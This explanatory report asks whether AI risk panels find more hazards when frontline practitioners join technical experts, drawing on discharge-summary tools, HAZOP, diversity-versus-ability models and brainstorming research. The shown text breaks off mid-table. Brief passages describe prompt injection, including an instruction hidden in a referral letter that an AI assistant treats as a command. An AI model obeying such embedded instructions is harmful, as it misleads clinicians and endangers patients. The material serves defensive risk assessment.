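# Does mixing frontline practitioners with technical experts improve AI risk identification?

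## What risk panels do and who sits on them

An AI risk panel works out how an AI system could cause harm, and how likely and serious that harm would be. Companies, hospitals and regulators convene panels before a system goes into use, and sometimes again afterwards. Some panels include only people who build, test or secure AI systems. Others also include people who work where the system will be used, such as nurses, teachers and caseworkers. Organisations disagree about which arrangement works better. The choice matters because a hazard the panel misses rarely gets a safeguard.

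One example is a hospital that plans to introduce an AI assistant for discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's general practitioner (GP) what happened during a hospital stay and what should happen next. Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust, has used such an assistant since August 2025, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026). Its manufacturer is NHS England, the national body for the health service, and the clinician responsible for the patient has to review every draft, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026).

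NHS England describes a summarising tool on the same data platform in the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), a collection of test reports published by the MHRA, the UK's medical devices regulator. The tool pulls in the notes staff wrote during the patient's stay. A large language model copies verbatim quotations from them for each section of the summary, and further calls to a model turn those quotations into prose. Another call produces a list of points for the clinician to check. The clinician then accepts each section, edits it or sends it back for a person to rewrite.

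The hospital has to decide who will look for what could go wrong. A software engineer might start with how the tool is built. If the model skips a sentence about a penicillin allergy when it collects quotations, the step that writes the summary never receives it. The supplier might also replace the underlying model with a version that behaves differently. A GP might start with what happens after the letter is sent. Nobody at the practice might open it, or it might go to the patient's usual practice while another practice is treating her on holiday. Both of the GP's examples appear in *Transfers of Care (Discharge Summaries and Outpatient Letter Standards) Clinical Safety Report* (2017), which the UK's Professional Record Standards Body (PRSB) wrote about electronic letters well before language models drafted them.

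### Finding hazards and estimating them

Risk identification means listing the ways a system could cause harm. Risk estimation then means judging how likely and severe each harm is. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) makes much the same distinction between identification, which uncovers potential harms, and assessment, which quantifies them so that people can set priorities.

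A panel can be good at identifying hazards and bad at judging how likely they are. The 2017 discharge project held multidisciplinary workshops, surveyed patients and professionals online, sent drafts to software suppliers and to clinicians who specialise in health data, and took the outstanding issues to expert user groups. It identified 35 potential hazards, some of them very specific. For example, hospitals may prescribe by dose while GPs prescribe by product, so a drug can become the wrong product when a discharge letter passes between them. The project's assessment of likelihood was much less useful. The entries carry scores from a risk matrix, but PRSB rated the risk level of every hazard "significant" because nobody had yet done any clinical safety testing. A hospital could use the log to decide what to look for, but the uniform rating would give it little help in deciding what to fix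 first.

Each task has its own measure of success. Coverage is the share of the real hazards that a panel's list contains: if *H* is the set of real hazards and *L* the panel's list, coverage is the number of items in both, divided by the number in *H*. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated panel gives a 20% chance, about 20% occur. Suppose the discharge assistant has 40 real hazards, and two imaginary panels examine it:

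| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards on the list | 30 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Coverage | 75% | 25% |
| Stated chance that each listed hazard occurs in the first year | 50% | 20% |
| Listed hazards that do occur | 6 of 30 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

Panel A finds three times as many hazards as Panel B but overstates their likelihood by a factor of two and a half. Panel B's probabilities are right, but it misses 30 hazards. With only ten forecasts, its accuracy could be luck, and because it gives every hazard the same probability, its forecasts don't help rank them.

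Both measures are harder to apply outside an invented example. Nobody holds the complete list of real hazards, so a researcher who wants to measure coverage has to build a substitute, for instance by pooling what every panel found. Calibration needs an event that everyone defines the same way, and studies of AI discharge summaries count omissions quite differently:

- At a Dutch hospital, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared 292 AI summaries with the physicians' own. Twenty of the AI versions (6.8%) scored two or less out of five for completeness.
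- An audit of 50 emergency department drafts in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found omissions in six cases, or 12%.
- Physicians in a Stanford pilot flagged omissions in 25% of the 100 summaries on which they gave safety feedback, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

A panel member could therefore find a study to support putting the chance of an omission at 7%, 12% or 25%. The studies examined different tools and used different thresholds for calling something missing. In the emergency department audit, physicians who wrote notes by hand left out the same items more than half the time, which suggests that many of those omissions were minor.

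Severity is even harder to judge, because knowing how often an error occurs does not show how much harm it would cause. The Stanford physicians judged one summary likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators then concluded that it posed no risk. Panels also cannot rely much on published research. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review of the field, found that only six of the studies it covered (20%) analysed failures and only one examined risks to patients.

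### What an assessment and a red-team exercise produce

An AI risk assessment produces a register of hazards with a judgment about each. The 2017 discharge log, for example, records each hazard's name and description, its possible causes, its effect on patient safety, a first rating of likelihood and consequence, the proposed remedy, a revised rating and a summary of actions. Most of these entries depend on people's judgment about things that have not happened yet.

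A red-team exercise is an organised attempt to make an AI system produce harmful or faulty behaviour so that its developers can correct it. The term comes from the US military, which assigned some of its own forces to play the enemy in wargames (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*). Testers of the discharge assistant might give it a record in which two consultants disagree about the diagnosis, or bury an allergy in the middle of a very long set of notes. They record the observed failures and the inputs that caused them, so that engineers can reproduce and fix the faults.

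Such a collection is of little use for estimating likelihood, because the testers go looking for trouble. TORTUS, a company whose software turns recorded consultations into clinical notes, found this in its tests for the MHRA. One of its safeguards blocks instructions that users type into a text box to make the model do things outside its purpose. The safeguard worked well in simulated tests full of deliberate attacks but had limited effect in real clinics, probably because real users rarely attempt such attacks. The red-team tests were a sound way to identify the risk, but anyone who used their results to estimate its likelihood would have overestimated the danger.

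### Practitioners, technical experts and people who are both

A frontline practitioner is someone who works daily in the setting where the AI system is or will be used. A technical expert is someone who specializes in how AI systems are built, tested, attacked or secured. A mixed panel includes both. The literature often uses "practitioner" for people who work on AI itself, but the 45 "AI practitioners" who brainstormed risks for Zhou and colleagues count as technical experts in this report.

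Frontline practitioners in different roles see different failures. Hospital doctors, for example, write discharge summaries, while GPs receive them. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 hospital stays in which 12 doctors who routinely write these summaries judged AI and clinician versions without knowing which were which. They approved 92% of the AI versions with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' versions. The team has yet to study whether GPs find the AI summaries useful. A mixed panel whose only practitioners are hospital doctors therefore lacks the knowledge GPs have from receiving the summaries.

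Practitioners also vary in experience. In the emergency department audit, one AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians worked from that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the error. Practitioners may also have learned a task only by doing it. Medical staff told HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, that they recalled no specific teaching on writing safe discharge letters.

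Some people are both frontline practitioners and technical experts, such as a doctor who treats patients three days a week and designs clinical software on the other two. A nurse who left the wards ten years ago to sell software is no longer a frontline practitioner. People with both kinds of knowledge can be very useful, but they make comparisons between the groups less clear, because a study that sorts participants by job title will put them in only one group. Organisations can also combine the two kinds of knowledge without such people. For NHS England's summarising tool, clinicians read synthetic patient records and wrote the questions that a good summary should answer. Engineers turned these questions into a measurement by having a language model answer each one twice, once from the notes and once from the summary. The summary scored zero where the notes held an answer and the summary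 did not.

### Other kinds of mix

Panel members can differ in discipline and demographics as well as occupation, and evidence about one kind of difference does not automatically apply to another. A computer scientist, a lawyer and a philosopher make up an interdisciplinary group, but they may never have worked on a hospital ward. Demographic mix concerns traits such as sex, ethnicity and age. Gillespie and colleagues argue that social media companies which relied on their own employees to judge content often underestimated the harms that women and marginalised groups faced. A company could act on that argument by hiring a more demographically varied group of engineers, without adding any frontline practitioners.

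Forecasting, the ability to attach accurate probabilities to events, is another separate skill, and familiarity with a task does not guarantee it. Nearly a third of the physicians in the Stanford pilot thought the AI tool saved them more than 15 minutes per summary, but the measured average was 2.9 minutes. The group was small and was judging a benefit rather than a risk, but these physicians were misjudging their own daily work.

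Patients bear the consequences of a bad discharge letter but do not work in the hospital, and HSSIB found that they do not always receive a copy. In that role, a patient representative speaks for affected people and is not a frontline practitioner.

Real panels tend to be mixed in several ways at once. MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a workshop that brought together people from healthcare, academia, regulation, policy and ethics, along with AI specialists and patient representatives. If a group like that lists more hazards than a group of engineers, the cause might be occupation, discipline, the presence of patients or a larger number of people. Attributing the difference to frontline practitioners would require a comparison that holds the other factors constant.

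### Accuracy and legitimacy

The two reasons to give someone a seat on a risk panel are accuracy and legitimacy. A member improves accuracy by helping the panel find more of the real hazards or estimate them better. Including people adds legitimacy when they have a right to a say, because the decision affects them or they will have to live with the system.

NHS England heard two kinds of concern when it showed its discharge tool to an advisory group that included bodies representing GPs, doctors, health workers and patients. The minutes, in NHS England's *Federated Data Platform Check and Challenge Group* (2025), record a warning that the tool could lose clinically relevant information, and the chair's concern that staff under pressure might cut corners. Testing could support or refute these predictions. Members also raised patients' explicit consent and asked whether patients would reasonably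 expect the hospital to use their data to validate a tool still in development, a question that reducing the tool's error rate would not answer.

The two reasons are connected, because people have to decide what qualifies as harm before they can count harms. PRSB included the patient's experience of care among the consequences it rated, so its log lists headings that patients cannot understand. A panel concerned only with physical injury would have left that entry out and, by its own standard, missed nothing. Once people have decided what qualifies, though, the evidence on whether mixing improves risk identification should be judged by accuracy. Patients or staff might still be owed a place on a panel even if they did not make it more accurate.

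### Where opinions divide

Supporters of mixed panels argue that frontline practitioners and technical experts know different things, so a panel with both will miss fewer risks. Supporters of technical panels argue that people who understand how a system works are best placed to judge how it fails, and that they can consult others when needed. A third group would settle the procedure first, because they think how a panel collects and combines its members' judgments matters more than who the members are. For instance, members might write down their answers privately before any discussion.

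They disagree on three questions of fact. The first is whether practitioners and technical experts find different hazards. If their lists largely overlap, adding a GP to a hospital's panel of engineers helps little more than adding another engineer would. If the lists differ, a purely technical panel will miss some hazards whatever procedure it follows, because none of its members has the knowledge needed to identify them.

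Another question is whether mixed panels estimate risk more accurately. Someone could want nurses and GPs to help list the risks but still prefer that people with data or a record of good forecasts estimate the probabilities.

The last question is whether practitioners will share what they know in a group discussion. A nurse may know that tired doctors on the night shift sign drafts without reading them, but may keep quiet when the supplier's chief engineer explains that clinician review will catch any errors. If that happens often, a hospital can appoint the right people to its panel and still produce the same list of risks the engineers would have written alone.

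## The case for mixed panels and the case for technical panels

Supporters of mixed panels argue that many hazards arise when people use a system differently from how its designers expect. For example, a tired doctor might sign AI-drafted discharge letters without reading them. The people who work with a system know how they actually use it. They find workarounds when software is slow, take shortcuts when a ward is full and adapt to local conditions that no specification mentions.

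A US Department of Energy safety standard, DOE (2005), describes a real case in which planners had to sample an underground waste tank connected to a hot cell, a shielded chamber for handling highly radioactive material. They interviewed people who had worked in the area more than ten years earlier and learned that staff had used hazardous cleaning solvents and routinely flushed liquids and debris down the drains into the tank. DOE judged that without the interviews, the first survey would probably have missed the mixture of chemical and radioactive waste, and the project would have lost at least three months.

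### Why industrial safety teams include operators

Chemical companies look for hazards with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through a plant's design section by section and uses guide words such as "more" or "no" to ask what would happen if, say, the pressure rose or the flow stopped. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, the method dates to 1963, when three people at the British company ICI spent several months examining the design of a phenol plant. Its use grew rapidly after OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, issued a process safety standard in 1992.

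In 2025 AIChE published a list of ten common faults in hazard analyses, one of which is an incomplete team. It recommends including engineers, operators, maintenance staff, safety professionals and managers, because operators may notice hazards that engineers overlook and design documents don't reveal. It advises companies to postpone a session rather than hold it without the right people.

Aviation specialists make a similar argument. An analyst can work through a system one function at a time and ask how each could fail, but this method misses some hazards. H. de Jong called these "functionally unimaginable" in a 2004 study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency. In de Jong's view, finding them depends on the creativity of operational experts. The US National Academies, which quote the study in a review of airport practice, add that bringing a second department into a session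 reveals that department's hazards and also those that arise where the two departments interact. The dose-and-product mix-up in the 2017 discharge log is this kind of interaction hazard, since neither the hospital nor the GP has made a mistake by its own rules.

These sources show what experienced safety engineers believe, and their agreement across industries deserves some weight. But they don't measure how much operators add. AIChE doesn't count the hazards found with and without operators, and the National Academies illustrate their point with a diagram rather than data. DOE chose its cases as examples of good practice. In another DOE case, craft workers, supervisors and safety staff went line by line through a plan to remove uranium from old equipment. The workers suggested ways to make the tasks easier or clearer, but DOE says the additional hazards were found during walks around the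 site and doesn't record who noticed them.

The comparison with AI is also limited because a plant operator on a hazard team may have run the process for years, whereas a nurse on an AI panel may never have used the tool. She knows the ward, so she can help more with hazards that come from its routines than with unfamiliar model failures.

### The "diversity trumps ability" theorem

Some supporters of diverse groups also appeal to mathematics. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, asked whether a group of people picked at random could solve a problem better than a group of the best individual performers. They concluded that under certain conditions "diversity trumps ability".

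Their model has a finite set of possible solutions and a function *V* that gives each one a value. One solution, *x\**, has the highest value. An "agent" is a fixed search rule, φ, that starts at a solution *x* and stops at φ(*x*). Agents in a group can take turns, each starting where the previous one stopped, until nobody can improve the result. The theorem requires four conditions:

- No agent makes a solution worse, so *V*(φ(*x*)) ≥ *V*(*x*), and an agent that has stopped gains nothing by searching again.
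- No agent reaches *x\** from every starting point.
- At every solution except *x\**, at least one agent can move on.
- One agent has a higher average score than all the others.

*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with four solutions and three agents. The table shows where each agent stops.

| Starting solution (value) | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
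|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (0.25) | *b* | *a* | *b* |
| *b* (0.50) | *b* | *c* | *b* |
| *c* (0.75) | *d* | *c* | *c* |
| *d* (1.00) | *d* | *d* | *d* |
| Average value reached | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Agent 1 is the best individual but gets stuck at *b*. A second copy would get stuck there too, so a team of identical copies still averages 0.75. Agent 2 can move from *b* to *c*, and Agent 1 can then go from *c* to *d*, so together they reach the best solution from every starting point and average 1.00. Even the two weaker agents, 2 and 3, beat Agent 1 when they cooperate. Starting from *a*, Agent 3 reaches *b* and Agent 2 continues to *c*. They never get from *c* to *d*, but they average 0.81.

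The theorem compares two ways of choosing a team from a population like this one. Hong and Page form a random team by drawing *N*₁ agents, with repeats allowed, and a top team by drawing a larger pool of *N* agents and keeping the *N*₁ with the best individual scores. They prove that, with probability one, there are values of *N*₁ and *N* for which the random team does better. A large enough random team almost certainly contains someone who can move on from each sticking point, so it reaches *x\**. A large enough pool contains so many copies of the best agent that they fill the whole top team, and they all get stuck in the same places.

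Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which the members of the top team differed from one another. They placed 2,000 solutions in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent had three step sizes from 1 to 12, in a fixed order, and moved ahead by a step whenever that led to a higher value. Over 50 trials, teams of ten random agents averaged 94.5 and teams of the ten best agents averaged 92.6. However, the agents differed little in ability. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing a team at random lowered its members' skill very little. Members of a real panel may differ far more in ability.

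### Thompson's objection and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found an error in the theorem. If two solutions have the same value, an agent can move from one to the other without improving anything, and a whole group can get stuck below the best solution. The theorem therefore needs the further condition that no two solutions have equal value.

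Her larger complaint was that the corrected theorem is trivial. She illustrated it with six agents, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a team that includes all six. Ten thousand throws will produce more than fifty copies of the best agent, so the top team will consist entirely of those copies. Unsurprisingly, the team with all six agents outperforms the team with fifty copies of one. An employer also can't hire fifty people from six applicants. Thompson pointed out that copies of an algorithm told to paint a house would all paint the same wall, while ten human painters would probably divide up the work.

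Thompson also objected to the simulation. Hong and Page credited the random team's success to its diversity, but when she built teams with the highest possible score on their diversity measure, those teams did worse than the median random team. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues defended part of the original result. They note that Page had already added, in a 2007 book, an assumption that deals with the missing condition. They also regard the simulation as more important than the theorem. When they repeated the simulation with teams of nine, the random team won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

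Grim and colleagues also convincingly answer Thompson's point about randomness. Hong and Page's measure compares step sizes position by position, so the agents (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different even though both use the same three steps. Grim and colleagues instead built teams that together used as many different step sizes as possible. These teams beat the random ones, which suggests that variety did help.

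Romaniega offers a shorter proof to show how little the theorem adds to its assumptions, and points out that it implausibly implies that a large enough random team always agrees unanimously on the right answer. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics have been wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated Hong and Page's models, accepts that diversity may sometimes beat ability but finds that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

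### When expertise wins

In the original simulation, an agent's high score on one set of random values was mostly luck and gave it little advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues argue that an expert should do well on new problems of the same kind, so they changed the simulation to make skill transferable. They assigned random values only to some points and drew straight lines between them, so that an agent could make progress by climbing a slope. A smoothing factor of 5 means that the random points are five places apart on average.

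This changed the result. *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, an earlier version of the study by Grim, Singer and colleagues, reports that the correlation between an agent's scores on two different problems was 0.16 without smoothing and 0.96 at a smoothing factor of 2. Beyond a factor of 4, teams of the best performers beat random teams. Their lead was small (0.760 against 0.756 at a factor of 6), and it disappeared when agents had a wider choice of methods. At a factor of 8, random teams won again once agents could use steps of up to 24 places instead of 12.

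Grim and colleagues also tested teams that combined top performers with random agents, which is closer to the choice a hospital faces. When all nine members searched at once and then continued from the best point anyone had found, teams with three or four top performers did best. When members took turns on smoother problems, the best number was about seven or eight. In both cases, adding one or two random agents improved a team of top performers. The best ratio depended on how the team worked together, so the simulations don't provide a fixed formula for staffing a panel.

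### What this means for a hazard panel

Hong and Page's model describes a search for one best solution, but a hazard panel is trying to make a long list, which makes the benefit of variety easier to see. Suppose the discharge assistant has 40 real hazards and an engineer has found 20 of them. A second engineer also finds 20, but 18 are the same, so together they have found 22, or 55%. A GP finds only eight, but six are not on the first engineer's list, so the two of them together would have 26, or 65%. The GP is therefore the better choice for the panel, even though she finds far fewer hazards alone than the second engineer. Hong and Page similarly write that a person's value to a group depends on the other members.

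The example relies only on counting, and it works because most of the hazards the GP names are new. The theorem can't show that this would be true of real GPs. Its third condition assumes that somebody in the population can always make progress, but a nurse and an engineer might both miss the same hazard. Hong and Page also limit their claim to functional diversity, meaning differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it, and people with different job titles may not differ in those ways.

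The model leaves out other difficulties too. Its agents never make a solution worse, but a real panel member can fill the list with false alarms. The agents also agree on the value of every solution, so the group keeps any improvement, while a real panel may dismiss a valid warning. Hong and Page say they ignored communication. Their work is a good reason not to choose a panel only by taking the top-scoring candidates, but it provides no evidence that nurses or teachers in particular would improve the panel.

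### Hazards without a frontline

Supporters of technical panels can point to hazards that no workplace has encountered yet. An attacker might hide an instruction in a referral letter so that the discharge assistant treats it as a command, and the letter could look ordinary to a nurse. Before a developer releases a new model, nobody has used it at work, and nobody can tell from experience on a ward or in a classroom whether it could help someone break into a power company's network.

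Such tests also take skill. A model may fail at a task because the tester worded the request badly or didn't give it the right tools, and an inexperienced tester could take this as proof that the model is safe. A 2012 simulation study, *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, summarises earlier research in which individual ability tended to matter more than diversity on hard technical or mathematical problems. Practical experience may even draw attention away from unfamiliar dangers. AIChE warns that hazard teams tend to focus on common problems and neglect rare events with severe consequences, and common problems are the ones people learn most about at work.

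Supporters of mixed panels can reply that local conditions often determine whether a security flaw causes harm. A ward clerk may know that everyone on the night shift uses the same login, which makes one stolen password much more dangerous. Security teams already rely on this kind of knowledge when they assess risk. A specialist usually leads the assessment, but the team includes IT staff and managers who understand the organisation and may know little about security.

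Supporters of technical panels have the better argument on dangerous capabilities, provided that "technical" includes specialists in the relevant science. A panel that wants to know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may well need a virologist as well as people who know how to test models. But a virologist brings scientific expertise rather than frontline experience, unless the developer intends the model for laboratories like hers.

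### False alarms

People without training may also report threats that aren't real. Tuma and colleagues (2021) found that 70 to 80% of the threats listed by security novices with no previous knowledge of threat analysis were genuine, while almost all of the threats listed by security experts were. At the novices' rate, a list of 50 threats would include 10 to 15 false alarms. If a specialist needed two hours to rule out each one, that would take 20 to 30 hours.

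Precision doesn't measure how many threats a person missed. Someone who lists one genuine threat and stops has 100% precision, even if they missed every other threat. The comparison also tested novices on security, the experts' own subject. Security specialists might produce many false alarms too if asked to list the ways a discharge letter could mislead a GP. The result is a good reason to help untrained people with a security analysis, but it provides little evidence about how well practitioners identify hazards in their own work.

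A panel can ask experts to check its list of hazards afterwards, so that a false alarm takes up only some of their time. This works only if the experts can recognise a real hazard outside their field. An engineer who believes that clinicians read every draft might cross out a nurse's warning that they don't, and the panel would lose the knowledge it invited her to provide. When hazards arise from how people work, someone who knows the work should help decide which entries to remove.

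### Time and secrecy

Larger panels are harder to schedule and keep more staff away from other work, and research on brainstorming suggests that output generally doesn't rise in proportion to the number of people. The National Academies report that US airports' risk panels averaged 15 people and sometimes had as many as 40, although Eurocontrol considers four to six ideal for brainstorming. The survey combined panels run by airports with those run by the federal aviation regulator, so the average may not be typical of airports' own panels. One trained assessor can work faster than a panel, which matters when an airport has to deal with a hazard immediately.

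A small panel can still be mixed. A hospital could replace two of six engineers with a nurse and a GP. It could also have a few trained staff draft the assessment and send it to the other participants for comments before a meeting, as many airports outside the US do. Leaving people out can itself cause delays, such as the three-month delay DOE estimated.

Technical panels can also keep secrets more easily, because each additional member could leak an unrepaired security flaw or a method for getting around a model's safeguards. Confidentiality agreements reduce this risk but can't remove it. For most hazards, though, practitioners don't need these details. A nurse can explain what happens when a summary omits an allergy without knowing which input makes the model omit it. Practitioners have sensitive information too. For example, a nurse who reveals that colleagues skip checks could get them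 into trouble.

Supporters of technical panels also respond to concerns about cost and secrecy by arguing that engineers can ask practitioners for information without giving them a seat. DOE's planners learned about the solvents by interviewing people who did not have to join the project team. But the planners already suspected that the site's history mattered, and they knew whom to ask. De Jong's "unimaginable" hazards are harder to find this way, because an engineer who assumes that doctors read every draft has no reason to ask a nurse whether they do.

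## The case that procedure matters more than membership

A hospital could put engineers, nurses and GPs on the same panel and still get a poor list of hazards. In an unstructured discussion, the first speaker may set the topic and a senior consultant may take up half the meeting. People who prioritise procedure think a hospital should fix these problems before it debates whom to invite.

People who argue that procedure matters more than membership usually recommend structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining judgments. In most versions, participants answer privately before any discussion. This limits anchoring (the pull of a first number or idea on later judgments) and status deference (giving way to a person's rank rather than their evidence). Three of the best-known versions are Delphi, the nominal group technique and the IDEA protocol.

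### Three procedures

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed Delphi in the 1950s for military forecasting. The members never have to meet. A hospital could use it for the discharge assistant as follows:

1. A coordinator asks each member separately how the tool could harm a patient.
2. The coordinator merges the answers, removes duplicates and sends everyone the combined list without names.
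3. Each member rates every hazard and gives reasons.
4. The coordinator reports the middle rating, the spread and the reasons behind unusual ratings. Members can then change their answers.
5. The last two steps repeat until the ratings settle or the panel reaches a limit set in advance.

The Delphi method can include far more people than a meeting can, and one study drew on 272 experts. But it often takes weeks, and participants can't easily ask each other what they meant. Their ratings may also converge because people drift towards the middle, without anyone learning anything.

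The nominal group technique, which the management researchers André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven described in 1971, fits into a single meeting. Members first write down hazards in silence. The facilitator then takes one item from each person in turn and writes it where everyone can see it, repeating the round until nobody has anything to add. This means a quiet member's hazards are recorded in the same way as the chief engineer's. The group discusses what each item means only after the list is complete. Finally, members rank the items privately and the facilitator adds up the results.

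IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The ecologist Mark Burgman, who also ran workshops comparing experts' answers before and after discussion, developed it with colleagues. It produces numbers, so it suits risk estimation better than risk identification. A panel might ask how many of the next 1,000 discharge letters will omit a recorded allergy. Each member answers in four parts:

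- What is the lowest plausible number?
- What is the highest plausible number?
- What is your best guess?
- How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

Members investigate the question and answer it alone. They give limits before a single figure, which encourages them to think about how things could go well or badly. They then see everyone's answers without names and discuss why they differ, but they don't have to agree. Each member makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these, often by taking a simple average.

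Members state different levels of confidence, so the facilitator first converts their ranges to a common level. If *L*, *B* and *U* are a member's lowest number, best guess and highest number, *c* is the stated confidence and *s* is the common level, the new limits are:

*L′* = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *s*/*c*

*U′* = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *s*/*c*

Suppose a nurse gives a low estimate of 10, a best guess of 20 and a high estimate of 40, with 60% confidence, and the panel wants 90% ranges. The ratio *s*/*c* is 1.5, so her range widens to between 5 and 50 while her best guess stays at 20. This rule of thumb makes the ranges comparable, but it can't correct for a nurse who is overconfident or underconfident.

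### Why talking groups produce fewer ideas

The best evidence for changing the procedure comes from research on brainstorming, in which a group calls out ideas and holds back criticism. Researchers compare a group that talks with the same number of people working alone, then pool the lists from those working alone and count duplicates once. They call the people working alone a "nominal group" because they are a group in name only, and the nominal group technique takes its name from this term.

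In a 1958 experiment at Yale University, people working alone produced about twice as many ideas as people working together. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991) combined the results of earlier studies and found that brainstorming groups generally produced fewer and worse ideas than people working alone. The loss was greater when people spoke their ideas aloud than when they wrote them down. It was also greater in larger groups, so it is likely to be a problem for the 15-person panels common at US airports.

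Groups may produce less than people working alone because members leave the work to others, fear looking foolish, or have to wait while someone else speaks. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) tested all three explanations in four experiments. People produced more when they expected the researchers to assess them individually rather than as a group, but whether they worked alone or together still made a major difference. Fear of judgment reduced the output of people working alone, but it didn't explain the gap between them and the groups.

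Waiting to speak accounted for most of the loss in ideas. In the fourth experiment, Diehl and Stroebe put participants alone in separate rooms and, in some conditions, used lights to let only one person speak at a time. Participants who had to wait their turn produced roughly half as many ideas as those who could speak freely.

Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, in *Production blocking and idea generation*, studied why a short wait does so much damage by imposing delays on people entering ideas at computers. They found that long delays broke up a train of thought and unpredictable ones made thinking less flexible. A nurse waiting for an engineer to finish has to keep her point in mind, so she isn't thinking of the next one. The nominal group technique also makes people take turns, but only after they have written down their ideas.

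A good facilitator can recover much of what is lost by working in a group. Offner and colleagues (1996) found that groups that talked with a facilitator's help did about as well as people working alone, while pauses and a flip chart made little difference. Stroebe and Diehl reviewed the research and concluded that even the best remedies had only brought group members up to the level they would have reached alone.

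These experiments are persuasive evidence that procedure matters, because the people in the two conditions were much alike and membership can't explain the gap. They apply less well to a hazard panel, because participants were mostly students answering questions that needed no special knowledge, so they had little to learn from each other. An engineer who hears a GP explain how practices handle letters might think of a hazard that neither would have listed alone. A longer list may also contain more false alarms. The research supports writing ideas down first, but it doesn't show that a panel should skip the discussion afterwards.

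### The mixed evidence on anonymity

Delphi and IDEA also hide who gave which answer, at least at first. Anonymity might help people to be frank, but it might also let them make less effort. Wöllner, Schweisfurth and Brem (2026), in *The impact of mixed-anonymity on brainstorming performance*, tested a compromise in two experiments published in July 2026. Students invented products for the student market, always working alone, under one of three rules:

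| Rule | Do evaluators see names? | Are the authors of the top three ideas announced? |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | No | No |
| Named | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed | No | Yes |

In the first experiment, each of 216 students worked under one rule. They produced 830 ideas, and the rules made no significant difference to the number of ideas, their novelty or their usefulness. Students under the mixed rule listed, on average, about a third of an idea more than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

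In the second experiment, 192 students worked under all three rules in turn and produced 2,225 ideas. This time, ideas produced under the mixed rule were more novel, scoring 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than anonymous ideas and 0.28 points higher than named ones. These effects are small (0.22 and 0.14 standard deviations), and again the rules didn't significantly change the number or usefulness of the ideas.

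The second experiment could detect smaller effects because it compared students with themselves, but it also used a different rater. People judged the ideas in the first experiment, and in two of its three samples they agreed poorly about novelty. GPT-4, a language model, judged the ideas in the second. In a separate test, its novelty ratings had closely matched people's, with a correlation of 0.88. The two experiments therefore differ in too many ways to show why their results disagree. The first experiment's low sensitivity doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because its tiny differences in novelty ran in the opposite direction.

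The students' feelings didn't explain the result either. In the second experiment, they worried less about criticism under full anonymity than under the mixed rule, but their ideas were more novel under the mixed rule. In both experiments, students who worried more listed fewer ideas, but this doesn't prove that worry held them back.

In another field experiment, Mickeler, Zunino and Kretschmer studied feedback on an internal ideas platform at a French business school. Anonymity increased the number of comments, but the comments were shorter, more negative and less constructive, and people were less likely to use them in their final proposals.

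A hospital therefore has a much better reason to collect answers privately than to hide names. But the students had little to lose from an unpopular snack idea, while a nurse who reports that her colleagues skip checks may have to work with them the next morning. Neither study tested whether anonymity would help her speak up.

### A threat catalogue instead of security training

Some procedures give participants knowledge as well as collecting it from them. One example is a threat catalogue, a reference list of known dangers, often with suggested safeguards. If people without security training could use a catalogue to identify threats as well as security experts do, an organisation would have less need to put experts on every panel.

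*The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) reported that, in air traffic management, people without security expertise who used a catalogue identified threats and safeguards of the same quality as security experts who had none. Labunets's doctoral dissertation, *Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2016), gives the details.

The researchers recruited 15 professionals from Italian air traffic management companies in May 2014. Over two days, each worked alone to assess the security of a remote control tower, where controllers watch an airport on camera from another site. A specialist taught everyone the same assessment method, and the researchers supplied a list of the assets to protect. Participants then had to identify threats and choose safeguards.

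Nine participants said they had security knowledge, and five of them worked without a catalogue. The other four used a catalogue, as did all six participants without security knowledge. Half of these ten received a catalogue written for air traffic management, with 32 threats in 155 pages. The others received a general German government catalogue, with 621 threats in about 2,500 pages.

Independent security specialists from industry rated the results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). A score of 2 meant that the threats or safeguards weren't specific to the remote tower, 3 meant that some were related to it, and 4 meant that they were specific to it. These were the average scores:

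| Group | People | Threats | Safeguards |
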